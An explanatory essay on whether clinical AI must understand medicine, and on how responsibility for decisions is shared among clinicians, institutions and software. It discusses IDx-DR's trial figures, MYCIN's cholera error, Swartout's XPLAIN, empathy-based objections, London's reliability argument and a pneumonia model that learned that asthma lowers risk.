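# Whether clinical AI needs to understand medicine, and how decisions are shared among clinicians, institutions and software

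## What understanding, validity and responsibility mean in clinical AI

Clinical AI is software that uses learned models to inform or make decisions about a patient's care. A learned model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer has adjusted until its outputs fit many examples well. Clinicians use clinical AI to read scans, estimate the chance of future disease and suggest diagnoses, and in most cases a clinician looks at the output before it affects the patient's care. One exception is IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its use without a clinician interpreting the photographs or the result.

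Philosophers, doctors and engineers disagree about whether clinical AI understands anything about medicine and whether it has to. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, since people use "understanding" and "responsible" in at least three senses each.

### How the systems produce an output

An image classifier turns an image's pixel values into a category. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how one such system, IDx-DR, works. Clinic staff take four photographs, two of each eye, and an algorithm checks their focus, exposure and field of view. Separate detectors then search for lesions that diabetes causes, such as small haemorrhages, bulges in the blood vessels and fatty deposits called exudates. Another learned algorithm combines the detectors' results to report whether more than mild disease was detected. Many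 other classifiers have no lesion detectors and use a single model to go from pixels to category.

A risk score estimates the probability that a patient has or will develop a condition. In a common form, the software multiplies each fact about the patient (age, say, or blood pressure) by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

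Here the x's are the facts and the b's are weights estimated from the records of earlier patients whose outcomes are known. Newer models are far more complicated. *My Doctor the Chatbot* (2026), a University of Potsdam interview with the medical ethicist Robert Ranisch, describes Delphi-2M, which estimates the risk and course of hundreds of diseases. A German-Danish group trained an older GPT-type model on long-term British patient data to create it, then tested it on Danish data. Ranisch warns against treating it as an oracle for any one person.

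A large language model (LLM) is trained to predict text, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It receives the patient's notes and the doctor's question as text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. *Advances in Large Language Models for Medicine* (2025) explains that a generation algorithm produces the answer from those probabilities. This procedure doesn't check the answer against the patient or a textbook unless engineers add such a check.

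An LLM agent is an LLM that other software runs in a loop. Some of the text the model writes is commands, for instance to fetch the latest blood results. The software carries out each command, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a final answer or an action such as a draft prescription. An early mistake can therefore affect every later step.

Any of these can be autonomous, meaning that its output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the individual case. The word can suggest that a system does more than it does. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* points out that IDx-DR identifies patients who need a specialist but does not give a final diagnosis.

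### Three senses of understanding

Semantic understanding is a grasp of what words and findings refer to, as opposed to how they tend to occur together. Medical texts often mention troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, soon after they mention chest pain. An LLM can reproduce that pattern, but whether anything in the model connects either term to hearts is disputed. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) approaches this question using Frege's and Russell's theories of meaning. John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about following rules without comprehension, also concerns semantic understanding.

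Biomedical understanding is a grasp of the mechanism that produces a disease and of what would change if part of that mechanism were different. This definition follows Varga's *Understanding in Medicine* (2023), which is about understanding disease, not language. Varga distinguishes understanding from knowing. A boy who hears from a reliable source that faulty wiring burned his house down knows the cause of the fire. But if he has no idea how wiring could start one, he doesn't understand the fire, because he cannot work out what would have happened had things been slightly different. A feeling of insight is not enough for understanding, since poor explanations can produce it too.

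Varga's main case is scurvy, which killed millions of sailors between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. Sailors knew by the early seventeenth century that fresh fruit, especially lemons, prevented the disease, while physicians blamed an imbalance of the humours and recommended bloodletting. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided twelve sick sailors into six groups and gave each group a different remedy. Only the sailors who got oranges and lemons were cured. Varga adopts the standard that X causes Y if some possible manipulation of X would, in the right conditions, change Y. By this standard, Lind had found a causal relationship.

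But Lind did not know why the fruit worked. He thought that damp air blocked the pores of the skin and that citrus dissolved the blockage. He later gave patients a concentrate of heated lemon juice, but the heat had destroyed much of the vitamin C. He never tested the concentrate against fresh fruit, and he eventually went back to bloodletting. In the twentieth century, researchers produced scurvy in guinea pigs through diet, isolated vitamin C and found that two enzymes need it to make sound collagen, a protein in skin, gums and bone. This explained why one disease causes such different symptoms. Knowing the active substance also allowed researchers to investigate how heat affected it.

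Varga concludes that biomedical understanding of a disease requires grasping a mechanistic explanation of it. He concedes that one case is weak support, and that doctors' understanding of many conditions is still fragmentary. The case also shows that a treatment can work without such understanding. Fresh lemons cured sailors of scurvy whatever Lind believed about pores, and his ignorance did harm only when he changed the preparation by heating the juice. Knowing the mechanism would have warned him about the heat, but a second trial would have as well.

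Clinical understanding combines biomedical understanding with a grasp of the particular patient's situation, experience and aims. Varga describes a woman of 74, loosely based on a published case, whose enlarged thyroid was pressing on her windpipe. Her doctor understood the disease and recommended surgery. The patient knew she would almost certainly die without it, but she refused because she did not want a scar on her neck. The doctor could explain the refusal but not understand it. That understanding came only after further conversation, when the doctor learned that in the patient's native Sicily such a scar recalls a Mafia practice and marks the bearer as dishonourable. The patient was protecting her place in social life, which is something a person might care about deeply.

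A patient's aims may not be settled before the conversation begins. In *What is Clinical Medicine?*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe describes a leukaemia patient, Diane, who declined treatment that offered a 25 percent chance of survival. Her doctor, who had known her for years, expected her to change her mind and needed several meetings to see the decision from her side. *Artificial Intelligence and Understanding in Medicine* (2026) argues that clinicians must also understand the social role of being sick, and that AI could make bodily processes more transparent while obscuring the parts of illness that involve values.

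In *Understanding Symptoms*, Scott-Fordsmand (2025) objects to Varga's account, arguing that clinicians order an X-ray to understand the body of the person in front of them, not to learn about fractures in general. Her example is a young woman with years of exhaustion and pain who improved on a self-help programme and then asked her doctor what was wrong with her. No established mechanism was available, so on Varga's account the doctor had little to understand, yet a long talk seemed to satisfy the patient. In *Review of Somogy Varga's Science, Medicine, and the Aims of Inquiry*, Lalumera (2026) argues that the fuller account in Varga's later book fits general practitioners better than radiologists or anaesthetists, whose understanding often depends on instruments, models and teams. This matters for software that reads scans, because in those specialties one person may never have had the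 whole of clinical understanding.

### Explanation, interpretability and reliability

An explanation is an account of why something happened, and understanding is the ability to grasp and use that account. A model is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow how its inputs produce its output, as with a risk score with six weighted factors. A doctor can redo the arithmetic of such a score without knowing why one of the factors raises the risk.

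Developers of opaque models often supply a post hoc explanation, which is produced after the output and may not match how the output arose. A common form is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the result most. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review of the clinical evidence, argues that a saliency map alone does not give clinicians the information they need. It lists the intended patients, performance in subgroups and known failures among the things they need, and most of the list is information about testing.

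Reliability is how often a system gives the right output under stated conditions of use. A system can be reliable without anyone understanding why, but its reliability can also vary for reasons an expert would recognise. Abràmoff and colleagues found that IDx-DR gave proportionally fewer false alarms in people over 65. They think this is probably because a membrane in the eye reflects more light in younger people, and software can misclassify the reflection as exudates. If so, the detector responds to an appearance that disease and healthy tissue share.

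### Sensitivity, specificity and the steps of validation

Validity concerns whether a system's outputs justify how people use them. For a yes-or-no test, the first two measures are sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears.

The IDx-DR trial had fully analysable results for 819 patients from ten American primary care practices. Expert readers found more than mild disease in 198 of them. The software flagged 173 of those and missed 25, a sensitivity of 87.4 percent. It cleared 556 of the other 621 patients and wrongly flagged 65, a specificity of 89.5 percent. The headline figures, 87.2 and 90.7 percent, come from a statistical model, which also corrects the specificity for the deliberate recruitment of higher-risk patients. A single accuracy figure would not separate these two kinds of error,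 and a program that cleared everybody would have been right about 76 percent of these patients without finding one case of disease.

Validation usually starts with held-out data, which are cases the developers collected along with the training data but did not use for training. External validation then tests the system on patients from places or times that supplied none of its training data. Neither step establishes that patients do better when clinicians use the system. To establish that, researchers need to compare patients' outcomes with and without it, ideally in a randomised trial.

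Results can change a lot between the laboratory and the clinic. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97 percent on a laboratory dataset, about ten points higher than in the trial. The drop is partly due to the trial's stricter standard, because its expert readers used three-dimensional photographs covering more than twice the area that the software analysed. Ordinary clinic conditions probably also contributed, since clinic staff took the software's photographs after four hours of training. The maker, IDx, funded the trial, although an outside firm locked the software and held the results. Another 40 patients had no complete expert grading, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent.

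Retinal screening has gone further along these steps than much of clinical AI. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a test of EyeArt, another retinal system, which had a sensitivity of 95.7 percent on 30,405 screening episodes in the English national programme, and a separate study of a different model in Zambia. It also cites a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100 percent. Higher completion benefits patients if treatment follows, but it does not show that their sight was saved.

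### Responsibility, accountability and liability

*Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) discusses the AI Clinician, an experimental system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system uses 48 items from the patient's record to recommend, for four hours at a time, doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Electronic records cannot capture some of the ways a body loses fluid, so the software might recommend more fluid for a patient who any clinician can see already has too much. If a tired doctor follows that recommendation, the patient could come to harm.

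Anyone or anything that contributed to the harm is causally responsible for it. That includes the doctor, the developers who chose the inputs, the hospital that installed the system and the software itself. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. Habli and colleagues say many philosophers require that the person had control over the action and understood it and its likely consequences well enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists a causal connection, knowledge and the freedom to act otherwise. The doctor controlled whether the patient got the fluid, but had no control over how the software arrived at the recommendation and perhaps no way to find out. When no person meets the usual conditions for moral responsibility for a harm, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

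Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to those entitled to ask, such as a patient or a regulator. Habli and colleagues treat moral accountability and moral responsibility as the same thing, but separating them is useful here because a doctor can owe an explanation, give a good one and deserve no blame. The duty also extends beyond the doctor. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* holds developers accountable for design and testing, institutions for local validation and monitoring, and clinicians for using the tool within its intended purpose.

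Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can fall on someone who is not morally to blame. The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* says that in hospitals, people often confuse legal liability with the separate duties of clinicians, institutions and vendors.

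### Four views and the questions that divide them

One view is that a medical system must itself understand what it outputs. *Hermeneutics as impediment to AI in medicine* argues that this is beyond AI, because human understanding depends on a history, a body and real dialogue. A second view is that tested reliability is enough. One writer quoted in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* calls accuracy a "necessary and sufficient basis" for responsible use. A third is that the clinician must understand, because the clinician has to justify the decision. A fourth is that we should judge the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software. Hahn, Samhammer and colleagues (2026) lend support to this view in *An actor-network-theory informed normative framework for the governance of AI-systems in medicine*, where they observe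 that a new AI system changes the roles, relationships and routines around it.

People who hold these views disagree on four questions. Do current models understand medical content in any of the three senses? Where they do not, does that lack of understanding harm patients? Can clinicians catch the errors of a system they rely on? And who is responsible for the harm when clinicians, institutions and software each did part of the work?

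## The view that a medical system must understand what it says

Doctors and philosophers who hold this view usually start from what current software lacks. The physicians Peterson and Rosqvist (2025) write in *Artificial intelligence and medicine* that algorithms do not understand the information they produce. Monajemi argues in *Why is the idea of AI completely replacing physicians a pseudo-problem* that AI has no body, has a limited grasp of everyday language and cannot exercise clinical judgement.

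Even if they are right, it does not follow that a medical system needs understanding, since doctors rely on thermometers, which have none. The view needs a further premise connecting understanding to something that patients or doctors are owed. Its holders could appeal to at least four such things: safety in untested cases, justification of the advice, care for the person who is ill, and someone who can answer for a decision. Caglayan, Slusarczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models in Oncology*, expect the level of true machine understanding to determine how much autonomy LLMs get in cancer care.

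### Validity: what happens outside the tested cases

The argument from validity runs as follows.

1. A clinical system will meet cases unlike any in its tests.
2. It is safe to rely on a judge in such a case only if the judge can tell whether the difference matters.
3. Only a judge who understands the disease can tell that.
4. So it is safe to rely on a clinical system in untested cases only if the system understands the disease.

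The computer scientist John McCarthy's criticism of a program called MYCIN, in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), is a clear example of this argument, though he did not set it out this way. MYCIN advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. The doctor answered its questions about symptoms, laboratory results and suspected bacteria with single words or stock phrases, and the program printed a course of antibiotics. It consisted of rules, each specifying an action to carry out when the facts about the patient matched a pattern.

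In tests where it was used as intended, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease who worked under the same conditions. McCarthy nevertheless called programs of this kind "brittle", meaning they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually give no sign when a case falls outside it.

In his example, a doctor tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, and it recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera also makes the patient lose fluid very fast. Without treatment for the fluid loss, the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up.

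McCarthy's *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, explains that MYCIN's rules went straight from findings to treatment without predicting what the treatment would do. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about those effects, but the rules recorded only their conclusions. A user could not ask what would happen if the patient got penicillin, or when the patient might go home. The program had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but nothing that represented illness or death. Cholera was also difficult to represent because the antibiotic is killing the bacteria while the damaged intestine is losing fluid. The AI formalisms McCarthy knew of described an event by the new situation it produced, so they could not describe a second process happening at the same time. He considered this a major unsolved problem.

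The cholera failure was also hard to see. Researchers identified the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and a doctor who typed in its name got the reply "unrecognised response". That reply is useless but harmless, because the doctor can see that the program cannot help. With cholera, the program accepted the name and printed a normal-looking prescription.

MYCIN lacked biomedical understanding, a grasp of how the disease kills and of what would change if someone replaced the lost fluid. The argument does not require a system to be conscious, since a program that modelled fluid loss correctly would have avoided the mistake whether or not it was conscious. It also does not require a system to understand language, since MYCIN's designers had deliberately avoided the problem of interpreting free English.

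A version of this view for LLMs concerns semantic understanding. *Differentiating hype from practical applications of large language models in medicine* (Roberson, 2025) retells a thought experiment by Bender and Koller. Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph. An octopus that is very good at statistics listens in on the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the line and answers in one person's place. The other person notices nothing until a bear attacks and she telegraphs for help building a weapon. The octopus has never come across bears or weapons, and might reply with congratulations or a remark about dinner. As with cholera, the replies pass every ordinary test but fail when a life depends on them.

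In the thought experiment, the octopus has no useful information about bears. Whether a model trained on a large part of the medical literature is in the same position is an empirical question. Roberson's example of partly invented references comes from ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old. *The imaginary patient. Fantastic health data and where to find them* makes the stronger claim that the architecture of text generators makes them unsuited to medical reasoning, because doctors must infer hidden disease from surface signs. But this argument is weaker than McCarthy's, because McCarthy could point to the prescription that would have let the patient die.

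The best reply to the argument from validity came up during audience questions at McCarthy's own lecture, which appear at the end of his *Common Sense Reasoning*. A listener pointed out that there are three parties, the program, the physician and the patient, and suggested that the patient is safe as long as two of them have common sense. McCarthy replied that with MYCIN the physician was supposed to supply the common sense. He said it was "not clear" whether MYCIN also needed it, though many other kinds of program clearly did. A physician who read the tetracycline recommendation would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too.

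This reply is sound only if a clinician reads the recommendation, and an autonomous system removes that clinician. Even with MYCIN, the experts McCarthy consulted disagreed about whether it was ready for use. Some would have let doctors buy the program on cassette if someone kept its database current, while others thought it was far from usable because it gave no warning of its limits.

A second reply is that a system can detect a dangerous difference without understanding it. MYCIN's designers could have added a rule that printed a warning for any infection of the gut, and that rule would have caught cholera. But someone who understood cholera would have had to think of the rule beforehand. The reply therefore works only for dangers that people foresee, and McCarthy was worried about the ones they miss.

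### Justification: showing that advice rests on medical principles

William Swartout, a computer scientist who did this work at MIT, began from how doctors consult each other. A physician who asks a specialist for advice may question whether the specialist considered some factor, and the specialist has to defend the answer. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, says the specialist must show that "sound medical principles and knowledge were used to obtain it".

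1. A physician may ask any consultant to show that the advice rests on sound medical principles.
2. A consulting program takes the place of a human consultant.
3. A program can meet the request only if it contains the medical knowledge behind its own rules.
4. So a consulting program must contain that knowledge.

Swartout's test case in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an earlier MIT program. Digitalis, a drug originally from the foxglove, strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but an effective dose is close to a poisonous one. A high level of calcium in the blood is one reason some patients are more sensitive to the drug. The paper reproduces the steps the program used to account for this. If the calcium level was above 10, or the patient was receiving intravenous calcium, the program set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75; otherwise,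 it set the factor to 1.00. It could print these steps in English for any doctor who asked.

But it could not print the reason for them. High calcium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, and several pacemakers working at once can set off a dangerous rhythm. Digitalis has the same effect, so a patient with high calcium should get less of it. The programmers knew this when they chose the number 0.75, but they put only the number in the code.

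In the spring of 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it wanted a temporary reduction in the dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The trials were informal and he did not formally analyse the transcripts, but they convinced him that doctors ask for reasons as well as methods.

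His solution, XPLAIN, was a program that wrote the digitalis program. It started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke this into smaller goals, such as anticipating toxicity, until it reached plain arithmetic. At each step it drew on a store of causal facts, such as that raised calcium can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, and a store of general treatment principles. One principle was that if a drug and a finding can cause the same harm, a patient with the finding should get less of the drug. XPLAIN recorded every step, and when a doctor asked for a reason, it built the answer from that record.

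This procedure ensures that the justification accurately describes the program. Swartout had rejected the easier method of storing ready-made explanations, because a programmer can change the code without updating the text, which then no longer describes what the program does. The same worry applies to an LLM's post hoc explanations of its own advice.

This argument requires a thin form of biomedical understanding, and it doesn't require consciousness. XPLAIN needed a stored account of causes and a way to put it into words, and someone could reasonably deny that this amounts to understanding anything.

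Swartout did not claim that a program needs this knowledge to give correct advice. A program can perform impressively without the reasoning behind its rules, just as a cook can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. The editors who introduce a reprint of his 1981 paper say that the Digitalis Therapy Advisor already adjusted doses excellently before he added anything. But Swartout thought explanations improve safety, because a rule of thumb can fail in an unusual case and a doctor who sees the reason for the rule may notice. He also predicted that most physicians would reject a program that only collected data and gave answers, though what they have a right to ask does not depend on whether he was correct.

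One opponent answers that medicine often has no established principles to show, so careful testing has to do instead. Another reply accepts Swartout's demand in full. The student who asked about the temporary reduction got a good answer from Swartout rather than from the program. If a developer, a manual or a colleague can supply the reasons behind a piece of advice, the physician has what a consultation should provide. Swartout's argument therefore shows that someone must have the knowledge and make it available. The program itself must contain it only where nobody else can explain why its rules are sound. That was seldom the case for hand-written rules, but it may quite often be the case for a model that learned its weights from millions of examples.

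### Care: grasping illness as the patient lives it

A doctor can have all the biomedical knowledge in XPLAIN and still misjudge what to do for a patient. *Artificial Intelligence and Understanding in Medicine* divides what a doctor must understand into disease (described by biomedicine), illness (experienced by the patient) and sickness (a social role). It connects these with the aims of transparency, certainty and empathy. According to the paper, AI could make diagnosis more certain and challenge accepted ideas about clinical empathy. It could also weaken people's confidence in what patients report about their own experience and make it harder for doctors and patients to understand each other. The paper offers a framework for later studies and does not conclude that a system must itself understand illness.

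Favaretto (2024), in *The Role of Sympathy in Critical Reasoning*, comes much closer to that conclusion.

1. To choose well between diagnoses or treatments, one must weigh how much each possible mistake would harm this patient's interests.
2. Weighing this properly takes empathy, which means imagining the patient's situation from the inside and feeling something close to what the patient feels.
3. Empathy draws on one's own experience of having human interests, and software has no such experience.
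4. So software cannot be relied on to choose well between diagnoses or treatments.

The manuscript version, *The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning*, takes its account of empathy from Kant, who held that we should not shun sickrooms or debtors' prisons. On its reading, the feelings we have in such places inform us by drawing our attention to what matters in another person's situation, which a sense of duty alone might miss. One objection is that empathy could mislead a doctor, because people feel most for those who are near or similar to them. Favaretto answers that Kant had in mind an effortful kind of empathy that includes correcting for this bias.

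In diagnosis, empathy is supposed to matter both when a doctor decides which conditions could explain the symptoms and when she then decides which of them to investigate or treat first. Neither decision depends on probability alone. It may be right to test for an unlikely disease first if missing it would be terrible. Favaretto's main example is software that predicts whether a cancer patient will die soon after starting chemotherapy. Suppose a patient will probably die within two weeks if she has the treatment, with a small chance of living much longer, but will almost certainly die in about six months without it. A correct prediction doesn't settle whether she should have the treatment. Diane, the leukaemia patient, declined treatment when she faced a choice of this kind, but another patient might have accepted it.

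Favaretto concludes that doctors should supervise medical AI closely and use it only for narrow tasks, even after a system has proved reliable. The evidence for making these limits permanent is weak. One example is an algorithm for clinical ethics that Meier and colleagues built in 2022 using 20 parameters, including whether patients want to make the choice themselves. Critics found no evidence that it would work outside the setting it was trained in, but one early prototype cannot show the limits of later systems. The other example is IDx-DR, which looks for a single disease in people already diagnosed with diabetes. Favaretto attributes this restriction to a lack of empathy, but a simpler explanation is that the makers tested the program only for that use.

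The strongest reply is that a system can ask patients what they care about. Varga's Sicilian patient refused surgery, and her doctor learned why by talking to her. Someone with no feelings on the matter could have asked the same questions. Favaretto anticipates this reply and says that software would not recognise when to ask, or would misread the answers, but researchers can test both claims because they concern performance. Favaretto also grants that empathy may not be needed for predictive accuracy, and does not claim to have proved that it is the only way to know what patients care about. This leaves room for software to supply the probabilities and a doctor to talk with the patient about what to do with them.

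Another reply compares the software with doctors. The Hastings Center's *Artificial Empathy* mentions research showing that empathy can decline during medical training, and Sensible Medicine's *Empathy in the Age of AI* says the sharpest decline comes in the third year, when students move from the classroom to the clinic. If patients can safely rely on a doctor who has lost their empathy, then empathy isn't strictly necessary for safe decisions. A defender of the view can say that such a doctor still has the capacity for empathy and could regain it. Crisis Response objects to a future in which machines provide the "empathy" while exhausted doctors do technical work. It recommends training doctors in empathic communication and redesigning health systems to support it.

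Favaretto's argument is about whether the system has weighed the possible harms correctly, which no one can tell from the tone of a message. A patient can judge whether a message is warm and may be glad of it, but that doesn't refute the argument. A blunt message can also rest on an accurate view of what the patient wants.

The argument from care is the only one here that clearly requires clinical understanding, and Favaretto's version also requires consciousness. Favaretto discusses the computer scientist Rosalind Picard, who thought machines might have feelings of some sort but expected them to differ from human ones because machines have different bodies. A conscious machine with such different feelings would still lack the experience that empathy draws on, so consciousness would not be enough. *Hermeneutics as impediment to AI in medicine* also stresses the body, which it says shapes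 what a doctor notices when taking a history or examining a patient. A weaker version of the argument would require only that a system represent the patient's aims accurately and give them proper weight. That version does not require consciousness, but it also gives no reason to think that software must fail.

### Answerability: who can give an account of the decision

Wagner (2026), in *Why care resists coding*, describes caregiving as a practice that stays answerable to the patient's vulnerability over time, and argues that patient-facing AI cannot straightforwardly replace it. Answerability can also support a separate argument that applies as much to a decision made in a moment as to a long relationship.

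1. Whoever decides about a patient's care must be able to answer for the decision.
2. To answer for a decision is to give the reasons on which one acted, to listen to objections and to change one's mind if they are good.
3. Only someone who grasps reasons can do this.
4. So nothing that lacks a grasp of reasons may be the one that decides.

This requirement is similar to Swartout's but stricter. Suppose a patient gets too little digitalis because of a calcium reading that later proves wrong, and her family wants to know why. XPLAIN could print a sound justification for lowering the dose, which would explain why the rule is reasonable in general. A doctor could give the same justification, but she could also answer for what she did by admitting that she should have repeated the blood test.

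Such an answer requires semantic understanding, because the reasons have to be about this patient and this blood test. It usually requires clinical understanding as well, since the family may object that the doctor ignored what the patient wanted. Whether it requires consciousness is less clear. If answering for a mistake includes feeling how serious it was, an unconscious system cannot do it. If it requires only the ability to follow objections and revise a decision in response, an unconscious system might qualify, and the dispute is again about whether current models understand reasons at all.

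The best reply is that a person can answer for what software does. If IDx-DR misses a patient's eye disease, the hospital can tell the patient that the program did well in its trial, that the clinic used it as intended, and that screening with it seemed better than no screening. Doctors already talk about laboratory tests this way, and nobody expects an explanation from the test itself. If this reply is right, the argument still allows hospitals to use the software, as long as they don't treat it as the one that decides.

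The hospital has explained why it chose to use the program, but the patient may want to know why the program cleared her own photographs. If the software is opaque, perhaps nobody can tell her. With a blood test, by contrast, a laboratory can often find out whether the sample was spoiled or the machine was faulty. People who think patients are owed only a good reason for the choice of test will accept the hospital's answer, but those who think patients are also owed a reason for the individual result will find it incomplete and may suspect a responsibility gap.

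## The view that tested reliability is enough

Swartout wanted a consulting program to show the medical principles behind its advice. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London replied that medicine often lacks such principles, and that doctors help patients anyway because they have tested what works. In his view, hospitals should likewise ask for good evidence that software is accurate at a stated task.

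### London's argument from the state of medical knowledge

1. Experts can justify advice by pointing to causes only in a field that knows its causes well.
2. Medicine knows the causes of many diseases, and the workings of many treatments, only in part.
3. Where causal knowledge is patchy, careful tests are a better guide to what works than theories about why it should work.
4. In such a field, choosing a less accurate system because people can explain it costs some patients a correct diagnosis, with no assured benefit in return.
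5. So in such a field, tested accuracy should come before explanation.

London gives structural engineering as an example of a field where causes are well understood. Engineers can calculate how a bridge will behave under load before anyone builds it, and can tell the public which parts of a design can be changed. Doctors seldom understand causes this well. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies patients' moods after half a century of using it. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) quotes London's remark that medicine's knowledge of underlying causes "is in its infancy". About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although researchers usually had a theory of why each should work.

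Some medical theories led to treatments that harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. Doctors gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, based on a theory of how the drugs worked that also proved false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. More of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

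London adds that doctors' own reasoning is often hard to inspect. When a patient is older or sicker than anyone in a drug's trial, the doctor adjusts the treatment by judgement, and an equally qualified colleague might adjust it differently. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London also cites decades of work by psychologists such as Paul Meehl and Robyn Dawes, who argued that simple algorithms often outperform clinicians at specific predictions and that professionals overrate their own ability.

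The mastectomy case is good evidence against trusting an untested theory but weaker evidence against asking for explanations, because a hospital can ask for both an explanation and a trial. The two demands conflict only when the explainable system is less accurate, and how often that happens is an empirical question. Pierce and colleagues accept London's conclusion for today's patients but think medicine should keep looking for causal explanations because these will improve future patients' care.

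London also asks for much more than a high score on held-out data. He wants developers to test a system on several datasets and then compare it with standard care in a prospective trial that measures outcomes patients care about. He says regulators should limit its use to the tasks it was tested on, and hospitals should keep auditing it. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* defends a more cautious version, in which at least lower-risk systems need not be explainable if they pass rigorous testing and review by a public body. Many published models would fail either standard. Cabitza and Jurman (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, complain of optimistic estimates that do not reliably predict performance in varied clinical settings.

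### Computational reliabilism

If nobody can follow how a system reaches its outputs, a doctor needs some other reason to believe them. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer a theory of what that reason could be, called computational reliabilism. Durán and Nico Formanek first developed it for computer simulations.

Durán and Jongsma first argue that making a system transparent does not solve the problem. Suppose one program classifies a mole as a melanoma, and a second program produces a heat map of the features that led to the result. The doctor now has to trust the second program, which may have ignored something important and may be just as hard to inspect. This is a good objection to post hoc explanations, but it has less force against an interpretable model, which doesn't need a second program.

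They argue instead that a doctor is justified in believing an output if a reliable process produced it, and that a process is reliable if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is an imaginary program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. A bad program might get ten doses right by luck, which would be no reason to trust the eleventh. The next dose from a reliable program is more likely to be right than the next dose from a program that was lucky. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, adds that reliability is a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, so a good track record is only evidence of it.

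Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators of reliability from the earlier work:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the program's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers find out whether a result reflects the core of the model or comes from some simplification in it.
- **A history of successful and failed implementations.** Methods that have worked before count in a system's favour. Durán's example of a failure is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses.
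- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the design, the data and the results make sense.

The last indicator matters because a system can score well without anyone having a reason to believe its output. Durán describes a neural network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from more than 1,850 identity photographs. Its AUC was 0.954, which means that it had about a 95 percent chance of scoring a randomly chosen photograph labelled criminal higher than a randomly chosen one labelled non-criminal. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that the original photographs contained some real pattern. Durán still denies that the network's output justified them in believing that anyone was a criminal.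 Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network's two categories had no connection to what researchers know about either.

Computational reliabilism is therefore more demanding than the claim that accuracy is enough, but also less definite. Durán admits he has no full account of how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict, so two hospitals could apply the theory and disagree about whether to trust dose-AI. Durán and Jongsma's position on transparency is also unclear. They say their theory does not require it, but they also propose it as an additional indicator and call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

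Like Favaretto, Durán and Jongsma hold that a correct prediction doesn't settle what a doctor should do. If a reliable algorithm finds that a premature baby is at raised risk of sepsis, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to keep discussing such decisions with patients or their families, even when the software is reliable.

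### The pneumonia model and the patients with asthma

Critics of London's view often cite a model that learned something true about pneumonia patients but whose use could have led to some of their deaths. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the case, which came from a large American project in the mid-1990s. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the weighted-sum method behind many risk scores.

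The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was real in the records because doctors had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than among pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit could have sent asthma patients home.

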